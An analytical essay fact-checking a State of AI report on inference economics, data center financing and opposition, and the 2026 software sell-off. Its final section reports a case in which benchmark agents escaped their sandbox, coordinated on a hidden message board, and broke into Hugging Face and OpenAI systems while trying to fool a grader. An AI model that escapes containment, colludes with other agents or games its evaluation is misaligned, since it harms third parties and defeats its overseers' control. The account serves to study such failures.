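If prices fell while revenue rose, the amount of work the labs sold must have grown faster than their revenue. Benaich doesn't calculate this growth, but his figures for price and revenue can illustrate it. Over eight months, or 2.67 quarters, a price that falls 47% per quarter drops to 0.53^2.67 = 0.18 of its original level, a 5.4-fold fall. Revenue rose 3.5-fold, from $30 billion to $105 billion. Since revenue is price times volume, volume would have grown about 19-fold (3.5 × 5.4).

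This would be an estimate only if several doubtful assumptions held:

- OpenAI and Anthropic cut their own prices as fast as the cheapest provider at each level of performance.
- The price of everything they sell, from legal research to small talk, fell as fast as the price of exam questions and chess puzzles.
- Subscribers, who pay the same however much they use, count as if they paid for each answer.
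- The two run rates are exactly eight months apart, and the labs calculated them in the same way each time.

The first assumption matters most, and Anthropic's small price cuts count against it. Zhu's figures give much lower results.

| Price measure | Fall in price over eight months | Implied growth in volume |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, fixed benchmark score | 5.4-fold | 19-fold |
| Zhu, average rate since January 2025 | 1.4-fold | 4.9-fold |
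| Zhu, January to July 2026 | none | 3.5-fold |

"Volume" in the first row measures work at constant quality, not tokens or hours of computing. One answer from a frontier model therefore counts as much as the many answers a customer could have bought from a cheap model for the same money. The world's chips alone couldn't have supported 19-fold growth. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in capacity for running agents at 4.6-fold in a year, or about 2.8-fold in eight months. Most of the remaining growth would have to come from models that need less computing for the same answer.

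### What is left after paying for the computing

Even with high revenue, inference is a good business only if customers pay more than it costs to serve them. AI companies long had a reputation for selling below cost. In a comment under Roodman and Bye's post, Nils Lehr suspects that investor subsidies explain part of the fall in prices.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have spent the subsidy on inference. In 2025, it took in $4.5 billion in revenue and spent about $2.7 billion running its models for customers, which left a gross margin of 40%. It lost money that year because it also spent $4.1 billion on training.

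Revenue has since overtaken computing costs for both. The 2025 row below comes from press reports that Epoch AI compiled, and the other two rows come from the investor data site Sacra's analysis of the filing.

| Anthropic | Revenue | Computing, including training | Left from each dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.5 billion | $6.8 billion | −51 cents |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 52 cents |
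| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 42 cents |

Sacra warns that these ratios aren't gross margins, because they include the cost of computing that doesn't serve customers. The margin on inference should therefore be higher than the last column shows, unless Anthropic has other large costs of serving customers, such as payments to partners who resell its models. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) estimated a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter. That was probably too low, because Anthropic had more than 44% of its revenue left even after paying for training.

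The fall from 52 to 42 cents shows how quickly the margin can shrink. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't get enough computing under its long-term contracts and bought another $5 billion of it at short notice. Such computing "currently costs significantly more", according to the filing. This purchase and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations turned an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. The net loss of $23.3 billion is mostly an accounting effect of the rising value of notes that investors can exchange for shares. Excluding stock-based pay and the donations, Anthropic had an operating margin of 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter.

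OpenAI is probably further from a profit. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Its revenue run rate was around $21 billion at the start of the year and passed $40 billion in August, so its revenue for the year will probably be less than $50 billion.

Benaich jokes that AI companies either die on the way to the frontier or survive by serving inference. But so far, most of the money from inference seems to go to labs that reached the frontier. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Lower prices and a different home market explain some of this, but a company that can offer only last year's abilities also has to sell them where prices fall fastest. Suppliers of computing are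 better off while it remains scarce, because they can charge Anthropic a premium.

Inference is already a large business, and Anthropic's is profitable excluding training costs, but investors expect far more. PitchBook calculated that Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion requires gross margins of 40% to 50% and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, five to seven times its annualized rate in the third quarter. The margins look achievable. The revenue depends on whether customers get enough out of their agents to keep increasing their spending. Nobody can know that yet, and Anthropic has already committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing.

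### Do the customers get their money's worth?

Customers' spending is some evidence that they find the models useful, especially when they pay by the token and could stop at any time. It is weaker evidence that the models make them money. A company may be experimenting, or may have told its staff to use AI without checking the results. If a few large customers account for much of the spending, the labs could also lose significant revenue if one of them changed its mind.

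In November, Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. A model that falls short can still be worth its price because it costs so much less than an employee, but somebody has to find and correct its mistakes.

Mira, another commenter under Roodman and Bye's post, argues that the cost of finished work includes retries, checks and the person who signs off on the result, and expects this total to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. If an agent does a job for $1 and an employee spends $20 worth of time checking it, a 13-fold fall in the price of inference lowers the total from $21 to about $20.08, a saving of 4%. An agent accurate enough to halve the checking time would save $10 of the employee's time, which would outweigh the extra expense even if the agent cost several times as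 much to run. This could be why many customers keep paying for the best model even though last year's quality has become so cheap.

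## Paying for data centers and getting them built

Anthropic paid a premium for short-term computing capacity because there aren't enough data centers to meet demand. To build one, a developer has to secure funding, a site with a permit, a power supply and chips. These steps overlap, and a project can fail at any of them. The figures in the State of AI Report cover different steps.

| Step | Figure | What it counts |
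|---|---|---|
| Financing | $733 billion | Capex that four hyperscalers plan for 2026 |
| Financing | Over $500 billion | Money that Nvidia's partners hope to raise over time |
| Site and permit | $68 billion | Planned projects that local opposition blocked or delayed in one quarter |
| Power | 4.2 gigawatts | Power that the cloud company CoreWeave has under contract |
| Operation | 1.5 gigawatts | Power that CoreWeave has switched on |

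Only the last row describes data centers that are already running.

### The hyperscalers' budgets

Benaich's $733 billion total covers everything that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta build or buy for long-term use, so Amazon's share includes warehouses as well as data centers.

The total comes from the companies' forecasts to investors, some of which are ranges. In April, Meta expected to spend $125 billion to $145 billion, Alphabet $180 billion to $190 billion, Microsoft $190 billion and Amazon about $200 billion, according to AllMind's *'Magnificent 7' earnings rush reveals AI spending surge*. Together, these forecasts add up to between $695 billion and $725 billion. After the July results, Industrial Info put the total at about $710 billion, nearly double what the four spent in 2025. Benaich's figure is slightly higher, perhaps because he used the high ends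 of newer ranges. These totals all predate the companies' third-quarter results.

Spending will probably rise further. Axios' *Nvidia's plan for Wall Street could add fresh fuel* (2026) puts expected spending by the same four companies and Oracle at roughly $800 billion this year and over $1 trillion in 2027.

Benaich stresses how much the hyperscalers can finance from their own balance sheets, and contrasts this with the EU's initial €1 billion for AI "gigafactories". But Fortune (2026) reported in May that the hyperscalers had also issued around $240 billion of debt since September 2025. The same article reported that the three largest had added roughly $700 billion of signed but undelivered orders in two quarters, which makes the borrowing look safer. Some of that safety, though, depends on AI labs such as Anthropic, which can meet its commitments only if its revenue keeps growing or investors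 keep lending.

### How Nvidia's $500 billion is supposed to work

Smaller cloud companies and AI labs can't borrow as cheaply as Microsoft. In 2025, *How Nvidia Became the Banker of Artificial Intelligence* put typical loan rates at 12% to 15% for AI startups and 6% to 9% for borrowers with Microsoft's backing. That six-point difference adds $60 million a year in interest on a $1 billion loan.

On 10 August 2026, Nvidia announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to finance such customers. The six firms' financing platforms are meant to raise the "over $500 billion" from other investors over time. The firms have signed memorandums of understanding, according to Brookfield, which are usually not binding. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia, Wall Street Firms Target $500 Billion for AI Infrastructure* points out that Nvidia named no projects and didn't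 say how much each firm would raise.

A typical deal might go like this:

1. A cloud company asks one of the platforms to finance a data center with Nvidia chips.
2. The financial firm estimates how much the data center will earn and what the chips will be worth later. If it approves, it raises the money from insurers, pension funds and other investors, with the chips as collateral.
3. The cloud company buys the chips, rents out the computing and repays the investors.
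4. If it can't repay, the investors take the chips and rent or sell them. In some deals, Nvidia covers part of the loss if the chips are worth less than expected.

Nvidia limits this support to 25% of a deal, or up to $125 billion across $500 billion of deals. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the same $125 billion figure, according to Babu and Binnie in *Nvidia partners with Wall Street giants to raise $500 billion*.

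The guarantee helps explain why Benaich calls Nvidia the "central bank for AI". Private lenders can keep lending when they know a central bank will step in during a crisis, and Nvidia's promise could have a similar effect. But Nvidia can't create money, and it sells what the borrowers buy, so it is more like a carmaker that arranges loans for its customers.

### Does Nvidia inflate the demand for its own chips?

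Critics call such arrangements circular. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes chipmakers that invest in the clouds that buy their chips, and labs that pay for computing with money they raised on the strength of those commitments. *How Nvidia Became the Banker of Artificial Intelligence* gives a 2025 example in which OpenAI was expected to spend $35 billion on chips for every $10 billion that Nvidia invested. At most 29% of that spending would be Nvidia's money. Nvidia's effect on demand could still be larger if other investors put in the remaining $25 billion only because Nvidia had invested first.

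Nvidia answers that the new platforms bring in independent investors, who judge each project for themselves. This is better than Nvidia lending to customers directly, because investors with their own money at risk have a reason to reject bad projects. But the guarantee weakens that reason. Suppose a customer borrows $1 billion, repays $400 million and goes bankrupt, and the chips sell for $350 million, leaving the investors $250 million short. If Nvidia's support covers the first losses up to its 25% limit, the investors lose nothing, so they had little reason to look closely at the customer.

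Much therefore depends on what used chips are worth. Nvidia points out that customers still rent the A100, a chip from 2020, and that the one-year rental price of the newer H100 rose from about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. But those prices come from a shortage, and borrowers are most likely to default when demand for computing falls. Many investors would then be trying to rent out the same chips at once, and Nvidia would have to pay on its guarantees just as its sales were shrinking. Axios' *Nvidia's AI revolution will be securitized* (2026) adds that these deals assume no lab will find a vastly more efficient way to build AI.

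Demand doesn't look artificial now, since Anthropic's revenue exceeds its computing bill. The objection is stronger for data centers that will open in a few years. SiliconANGLE cites the fiber-optic cables of 2000, which served a real technological revolution but still ruined many of the companies that laid them.

### Who wants a data center nearby?

The next obstacle is local opposition. Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,000 American adults by phone between 2 and 18 March, with a margin of error of four percentage points. Of all respondents, 71% opposed an AI data center in their area, including 48% who strongly opposed it, while 27% were in favor. For a local nuclear plant, 53% were opposed and 45% in favor.

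Gallup worded the two questions similarly and rotated their order, but it said the data center would "support artificial intelligence, or AI, technology" and described the nuclear plant as "one of the ways to provide electricity". Everybody needs electricity, and many people dislike AI, so part of the 18-point gap may reflect what the buildings are for. The interview was also mainly about the environment, and Gallup had already asked respondents how much they worried about the environmental impact of AI data centers, which may have reminded them of the drawbacks.

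The wording probably doesn't explain most of the opposition, though. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports a separate survey from April in which half of the opponents mentioned the resources that data centers use, especially water and energy, and 55% of supporters mentioned jobs. Opinion seems to have worsened since then. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) cites a summer survey by the Pew Research Center in which 54% of adults considered data centers mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January.

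### Blocked or only delayed?

People who oppose a data center in a poll don't necessarily turn up at a zoning hearing, so Benaich also cites Data Center Watch, a research project of the company 10a Labs. It counted at least 45 projects, worth nearly $68 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the second quarter.

Benaich correctly writes "blocked or delayed", but his figure doesn't show how much investment opponents have stopped. A blocked project has lost its permit or its developer, while a delayed one may open a few months late. Uko (2026), in *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*, treats the whole amount as blocked. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, gives no separate totals for blocked and delayed projects and offers the full report for sale.

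*Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026), a newer count that covers only cancellations, reports that community opposition stopped 16 American projects worth an estimated $64 billion in the third quarter, up from seven projects a year earlier. Local governments rejected seven of the 16 and stopped four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. These figures come from a different organization, Relae, so subtracting them from Data Center Watch's total wouldn't give the number of delayed projects. They show that cancellations are common and that some of the canceled projects are very large, worth an estimated $4 billion on average.

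Even a cancellation may not reduce the total amount of computing. A company can build somewhere else, and Fortune says that for hyperscalers a blocked permit is "a routing problem, not a stop sign". Some developers sue and win, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*. Other cancelled projects might never have opened anyway. SemiAnalysis argues that there are far too many early-stage proposals, and that developers often announce them before getting financing or ordering equipment.

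The share of projects affected also depends heavily on which total they are compared with. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the projects in Data Center Watch's count made up more than half of the large projects the group began tracking that quarter. But Industrial Info values all American data centers due to start construction between 2026 and 2028 at $2.48 trillion, and $68 billion is less than 3% of that. The first comparison probably exaggerates the effect of opposition, because a group that tracks political risk is likely to notice contested projects first. The second understates it, because it compares three months of opposition with three years of plans, many of them speculative.

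The second-quarter total was about half that of the first quarter, for which Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted 75 projects worth approximately $130 billion. Very effective opposition could lower the total, since the count leaves out developers who stay away because of a local ban. Independence County in Arkansas banned new data centers through 2031 without having received a specific proposal, and Santa Fe County in New Mexico paused construction for 18 months.

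### The November ballot measures

Benaich published before the effect of the backlash on the November elections was known, and he graded last year's prediction about that effect a partial success. By late September, Data Center Watch had counted 17 ballot measures on data centers that had advanced during the 2026 election cycle, and another 10 proposals that hadn't. They covered issues including zoning, noise, energy and water use, and whether voters must approve new projects. On 3 November, voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them.

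These results confirm that people will vote against data centers as well as criticize them in polls. They are weaker evidence about the country as a whole, because measures are most likely to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong. The issue's effect on races between candidates is also less clear. In September, Data Center Watch found little evidence that a candidate's position on data centers consistently determines who wins.

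Benaich writes that local consent is "already determining which projects can proceed". That is true of many sites, and the November votes strengthen his case. But developers are still proposing new data centers. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counts 84 new proposals worldwide in the first half of 2026 for data centers of more than 100 megawatts each, and calls the level of new proposals historic.

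### From contracted power to running chips

A data center needs electricity as well as a permit. CoreWeave, which rents out computing for AI, had 1.5 gigawatts of active power at the end of June and 4.2 gigawatts of contracted power by 11 August. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Contracted power is what a company has secured the right to use, sometimes at a site where construction has barely begun. Active power is what it can already use to run servers. Power stays under contract after it becomes active, so the contracted figure normally includes the active one. The difference between them suggests that CoreWeave still had about 2.7 gigawatts to switch on, though the two figures are dated six weeks apart.

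Developers who can't get enough power from the grid increasingly plan their own power plants. *How AI is powered* (2026), by the advocacy group Better Data Center Project, identifies 177 gigawatts of gas capacity planned for this purpose, 42 times CoreWeave's contracted power. Much of this planned capacity may never be built. Gas plants can also provoke further local opposition, which may make permits harder to get.

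*Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that in February the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30% to 50% of the 140 American data centers due in 2026 would be late. Sightline blamed power constraints, shortages of grid equipment and local opposition. SemiAnalysis objects that almost all the projects behind such estimates were at an early stage and were never going to open in 2026.

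A delay is most expensive after the chips have arrived. An H100 rented at $2.35 an hour brings in about $20,600 in a year of continuous use. If 100,000 of them wait a year for electricity, their owner loses about $2 billion in rent and still has to repay the loan. A delayed project can therefore cost investors more than a blocked one, which usually fails before anyone has bought the chips.

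## AI and the software industry

The agents that need all this computing also compete with software that companies already pay for. In early February 2026, fear of this competition made software shares fall sharply. Jeffrey Favuzza of the investment bank Jefferies called it the "SaaSpocalypse", according to Bloomberg's *‘Get Me Out’: Traders Dump Software Stocks As AI Fears Erupt*. SaaS, or software as a service, is software that customers subscribe to and use over the internet. Benaich writes that software stocks lost nearly $285 billion in two weeks, but that figure is the loss for a single day and includes many companies that don't make software.

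### What Claude Cowork does

Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, in January. The user gives Claude access to a folder on their computer and sets it a task, such as turning screenshots into a list of expenses. Claude makes a plan, reads and edits the files, and asks before taking any significant action, according to Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026).

On 30 January, Anthropic added 11 plugins to Cowork. A plugin is a set of files that specify how Claude should do a particular job, which data to use and which commands to offer. Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins* describes a legal plugin that reviews documents and flags risks, a finance plugin that analyzes accounts and builds financial models, and a marketing plugin that drafts content and plans campaigns.

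The product that set off the selloff was modest. It was an early test version for paying users, it didn't run on Windows until 10 February, and Anthropic said on its website that licensed attorneys should review everything the legal plugin produced. Startups such as Harvey and Legora were already selling AI tools to lawyers. But Anthropic also builds the underlying models, as Reinicke, Easton and Ren point out in *Anthropic AI tool sparks selloff from software to broader market*, so it could compete with both legal publishers and the startups that depend on models like its own.

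### Where the $285 billion comes from

On Tuesday, 3 February, the selling began in London with Experian, RELX and the London Stock Exchange Group, which all sell data or business information. It spread to LegalZoom and to Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw. Thomson Reuters shares had their worst day ever. A Goldman Sachs basket of American software stocks fell 6%. In Asia, Infosys lost 7.1% and the accounting software company Xero fell as much as 16%, according to Easton, Ren and Reinicke in *Anthropic AI tool sparks US$285 bil rout in software*. Investors also sold shares in firms that lend to software companies, such as Blue Owl, which fell as much as 13%.

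Reinicke and colleagues put that day's losses across software, financial services and asset management at roughly $285 billion. Benaich gives the right number but applies it to the wrong period and group of companies, which makes the sell-off look smaller than it was. The same error is in Air Street Press' February newsletter, and the fact-checkers apparently missed it eight months later.

| What the figure covers | Period | Loss in market value |
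|---|---|---|
| Software, financial services and asset management | 3 February | $285 billion |
| 164 stocks in the same three sectors | Week to 6 February | $611 billion |
| S&P 500 software and services index | 28 January to 5 February | About $1 trillion |

The second figure comes from Bloomberg (2026) and the third from Singh and Ahmed of Reuters. The periods overlap, so the losses can't be added together.

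Cowork accounts for only part of the trillion-dollar loss. Microsoft lost $357 billion in market value in one day in late January, after slower growth in its cloud business worried investors about its AI spending. If that day falls within the period, as it seems to, it accounts for over a third of the total. The main American software fund had also been falling for several days before the plugins came out. It lost 15% in January, its worst month since 2008, according to Axios' *The AI disruption in software is here* (2026). The plugins seem to have made an existing decline much worse.

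Three weeks later, on 24 February, another Anthropic announcement pushed shares up. The company said it was developing plugins with partners including FactSet, DocuSign and the London Stock Exchange Group, and the partners' shares rose by 0.4% to 5.3%, according to Reuters (2026). The wider recovery took much longer. An index of 153 enterprise software companies had fallen 23.8% by 10 April, according to 钛媒体's *2026企业软件AI发展趋势报告* (2026). By September, shares were back to roughly their earlier level, according to *The SaaSpocalypse was more like a RenaiSaaS* (Tedeschi, 2026), an analysis for the payments company Stripe.

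### Why shares fell while profits grew

During the sell-off, analysts raised their forecast for 2026 profit growth at S&P 500 software companies to 19%, from 16% a few months earlier. Yet Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, was trading at 14 times its expected annual profit, compared with an average of 46 over the previous decade.

These facts are compatible because a share's price depends on profits many years away. In a simple model, a company is worth

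next year's profit / (required return − yearly growth)

Investors who want a 10% return and expect profits to grow 5% a year forever will pay 20 times next year's profit. If they lower their growth forecast to 3%, they will pay about 14 times, or 29% less, even though next year's profit is the same.

In February, Benaich argued that investors were revaluing distant profits in this way, and that the next results would help show whether they had overreacted. The results have been good so far. Tedeschi's index tracks payments to about 72,000 software businesses that don't sell AI. It grew 14% between May and December 2025, and another 21% over an equally long period from January. The typical business slowed down during the sell-off but has since caught up. The index covers only payments made through Stripe and doesn't measure costs, but public companies also kept growing. Sixty of them grew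 by about 13%, according to IDC's *The Aggregate Number Is Lying to You* (2026), slightly faster than the market's 12.1% in 2025.

These results rule out an immediate collapse, which few investors had predicted, but they are weak evidence about the long run, as Goldman Sachs' Ben Snider had warned in February. In the example above, the lower growth rate cuts the share price by 29% at once but reduces profits by only about 1% after six months, too little to notice in a quarterly report.

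### Cybersecurity shares after Mythos Preview

Cybersecurity shares fell further and recovered more strongly. In February, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each lost nearly 10% in a day after Anthropic introduced a tool that finds flaws in code and suggests fixes, according to B2B News' *Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears* (2026). Shares fell again in late March, when a leak revealed that Anthropic was testing Mythos, a model that is very good at finding such flaws.

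They fell again in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* described the drop as surprising because CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among the companies working with Anthropic to use the model for defense.

Investors feared that customers would need fewer security products if a model could find and fix the flaws itself. Benaich calls this "a silly take" because such models also increase the demand for defense. *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (Kumaresan, 2026) reports that the investment bank Stephens had made a similar argument after the leak. Attackers can use AI too, and AI-assisted attacks rose sharply in the fall.

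Investors soon came around to this view. In May, shares of Palo Alto Networks rose 57% and those of CrowdStrike 64%, the best month ever for both, according to Bloomberg's *AI Fuels $280 Billion Cybersecurity Rally as Earnings Test Looms* (2026). Both stocks reached record highs in August, The Next Web reports in *Cybersecurity stocks hit record highs, and one analyst target lasted a morning*.

*Mythos rejuvenated the cybersecurity sector* credits the model with the rally in shares that investors had earlier sold because of it. Such price moves are weak evidence that demand is rising or falling. In the same article, Joseph Gallo of Jefferies says investors probably got ahead of themselves, since many of the benefits will take years. I think Benaich's argument is sound, but confirming it will require sales figures rather than share prices.

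### Three ways an agent can affect a software company

Benaich writes that agents could push down a software company's prices, enlarge its market or help a competitor replace it. The outcome depends a great deal on how the company charges.

Many software companies charge per user, or "seat". This has worked well because a customer with more employees usually gets more out of the software. With agents, the number of seats no longer reflects how much a customer gets out of it. investingLive (2026) describes an agent that uses a single subscription to fetch data for everyone in the company who needs it.

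Suppose a company pays $100 per month for each of 100 employees to use a program for customer records. It then gets an agent that looks up and updates most of the records, so only 40 employees still need to log in.

| Outcome | The seller's yearly revenue |
|---|---|
| No agent, 100 users | $120,000 |
| Agent, 40 users | $48,000 |
| Agent, 40 users, plus $1 for each of 10,000 agent tasks a month | $168,000 |
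| The customer switches to a competitor | $0 |

In the second row, the seller loses 60% of its revenue, although the program stores as many records as before and is just as useful. Charging for the agent's tasks would make up for the loss at 6,000 tasks a month and increase revenue above that. But the customer might refuse to pay per task, particularly if a competitor doesn't charge for tasks.

Salesforce may be experiencing two of these effects at once. Its product for building agents, Agentforce, reached $1.2 billion in annual recurring revenue while growth in Salesforce's core business slowed, according to Forrester's *2026 H1 Enterprise Software Earnings Reveal A New Vendor Power Play*. The slowdown could also have other causes.

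There is better evidence that the market as a whole is growing. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* estimates that companies will spend $177 billion on deploying AI this year. Only 22% of this, or about $39 billion, will come out of software budgets, according to SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026), so most of it won't directly displace spending on other software. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and benefits if people believe its estimate. Established software companies also won't necessarily get the new money, since much of it goes to the AI labs.

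Cheap AI could also shrink the market, so AI can destroy software companies even if spending on AI fails to pay off. If ten AI companies compete to replace a $120,000 program, they may push its price down to $10,000, which ruins the original seller without making any of the ten rich. This is a counterexample to Dubach's argument in *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* that investors were contradicting themselves by betting on both outcomes.

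### Does an incumbent's data protect it?

Benaich asks whether an established software company's data is still a "moat", an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. One reason to think so is that agents need accurate records to work with. A business may have kept its customer records in one program for 15 years, with rules about who may see them and connections to its billing and email. Moving all this is expensive, and a mistake could be worse than paying for another year's subscription. According to Bain, customers also say they would prefer to buy AI from their existing suppliers, whom they trust, though most of those suppliers have yet to offer anything compelling.

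The reply is that a software company can keep its data and still lose most of the growth. *Software is Dead?!* (2026), by the investment firm Activant, distinguishes "systems of record", which store information, from "systems of intelligence", which act on it. If an AI company supplies the agent that acts on this information, the older program could become a background database that employees rarely open. The software company would then struggle to raise its price, even though customers would find the program hard to replace.

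How well a software company is protected from competitors probably depends on who owns the data. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, and a competitor can't reproduce it by writing better software. Salesforce mostly stores records that belong to its customers, who can take them elsewhere with some trouble, and AI agents may make the move easier. Programs that mainly pass work from one person to the next have even less protection. IDC (2026) found in February that companies selling this kind of software, or selling to small businesses, looked particularly exposed.

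### Building software instead of buying it

A customer can also replace a program by building its own. In Air Street Press' February newsletter, Benaich wrote that he has long invested based on the idea that companies can rebuild core work in law, finance and marketing around AI at a fraction of the cost. If he is right, some customers could do this rebuilding themselves by "vibe coding", or describing the program they want and letting an AI write it. Activant sees vibe coding as one of many small risks that add up, rather than as the real risk on its own.

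A company that builds its own software also has to maintain it. Suppose a company takes a week to build a replacement for a $30,000-a-year subscription. If an engineer who costs $200,000 a year then spends a quarter of their time fixing it, keeping it secure and adding what colleagues ask for, the upkeep alone costs $50,000 a year. Building would make sense only if agents did much of the upkeep, or if the company needed only a small part of what the subscription offers. This is a reason to expect customers to build simple tools long before they replace their payroll software.

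### Do AI companies grow faster because of AI?

Older software companies look more threatened if new ones are growing much faster. Benaich cites preliminary second-quarter data from Standard Metrics, which collects financial data from startups. The data compare "AI-native" companies, built around AI from the start, with companies that added AI to existing software.

| Annualized revenue | AI-native | AI added later |
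|---|---|---|
| $1 million to $20 million | 256% | 90% |
| Above $20 million | 172% | 53% |

These are yearly growth rates at the 75th percentile, so three quarters of the companies in each group grew more slowly. The gap between AI and non-AI companies depends on the percentile chosen. In Standard Metrics' *Private Market Report 2025 Year in Review* (2026), the median AI company with more than $20 million in revenue grew 30%, against 27% for the median non-AI company. At the 90th percentile, the figures were 262% and 211%. That report covers an earlier period and divides the companies differently, so it doesn't contradict Benaich's figures, but it suggests that a few very fast growers account for much of AI companies' advantage among larger companies.

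High Alpha's *Does It Pay to Be AI-Native?*, which uses another data set, also shows AI-native companies growing faster than others. Among companies with $1 million to $5 million in revenue, AI-native ones grew 110% and the rest 40%. Between $20 million and $50 million, the figures were 60% and 35%. The gap therefore seems real. Benaich suspects that AI causes it, but that is harder to tell.

Part of the gap could be due to selection effects, meaning differences between the two groups of companies other than their use of AI. Age is probably the most important. A company that goes from $1 million to $10 million in revenue in two years grows 216% a year, while one that takes eight years grows 33%. AI-native companies are mostly young, so those with $10 million in revenue must have grown fast. Companies that added AI later had an existing product and may have taken much longer. Comparing companies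 with similar revenue doesn't remove the difference in age.

Failures can also distort the comparison. Suppose each group starts with 100 companies, and the slowest growers shut down and drop out of the data. If 60 AI-native companies fail, the 75th percentile of the remaining 40 is roughly the tenth-best of the original 100. If only 20 fail in the other group, its 75th percentile is roughly the twentieth-best. The AI-native group would look stronger partly because more of its companies had failed.

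Standard Metrics' *Startup Benchmarking Report* draws on more than 10,000 venture-backed startups. A sample this large reduces the role of chance, but it doesn't make AI-native startups and other startups any more alike. If investors prefer AI-native startups, those companies will also have more money for salespeople and advertising, and possibly better founders.

Even without selection effects, the comparison wouldn't quite test Benaich's suspicion. AI-native companies *sell* AI, so they may be growing because customers want to buy it. An accounting software company that starts using agents internally wouldn't benefit from that demand in the same way.

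Tedeschi's index leaves out AI companies, so his data allow a rough check. Young software businesses still grew particularly fast, which supports age as part of the explanation. Their growth also sped up before they led older businesses in using Stripe's AI tools. It began to rise sharply in mid-2025, but at the start of 2026 they were still less likely than older businesses to use the tools, and they moved ahead only in April. Stripe's data cover only some of the AI that a business uses, so AI may have helped earlier.

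## AI agents and cyberattacks

Benaich's main example of the harm agents can do is a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the company without anyone ordering them to. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking somebody without authorization. According to TechInformed, the International AI Safety Report 2026 had found no reports of fully autonomous attacks earlier in the year, and judged that AI systems could not reliably carry out long attacks without people.

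### From a test to an attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, and the agent must use that flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block such work. It relied on a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, to keep the agents off the internet and away from one another.

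Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

The agents got out through an internal server that supplied them with software packages. They found they could use it to leave notes for one another and to fetch things from the internet. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

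| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note on the server, asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server, and around this time an OpenAI team notices some of the activity |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator access to the server. OpenAI's on-call staff investigate an alert and let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | The agents' traffic crashes the server. OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the notes, and resumes testing |
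| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online and shares them |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 19–21 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity, and it tells Hugging Face and the public |

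On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack affected its own data.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Benaich gives these figures correctly. The breach could have been much worse, since many people download software from Hugging Face, but the company found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets. The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, which the essay doesn't mention. They could read 956 stored secrets there, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

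### Why about 700 agents joined

The best account of the agents' behavior is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR and one at Redwood Research who spent six days at OpenAI. They analyzed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

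OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and 700 of those took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in.

By then, the agents could already calculate the flag for any task, which they had worked out how to do within hours of setting up the board. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a grader would go through their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained through the intended flaw. So they looked for a way to fool the grader, and hoped to learn how it worked from data at Hugging Face. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the grader. The grader was the main motive for around 60 of them, while around 30 mostly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

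OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated, so their attack on another company was unnecessary.

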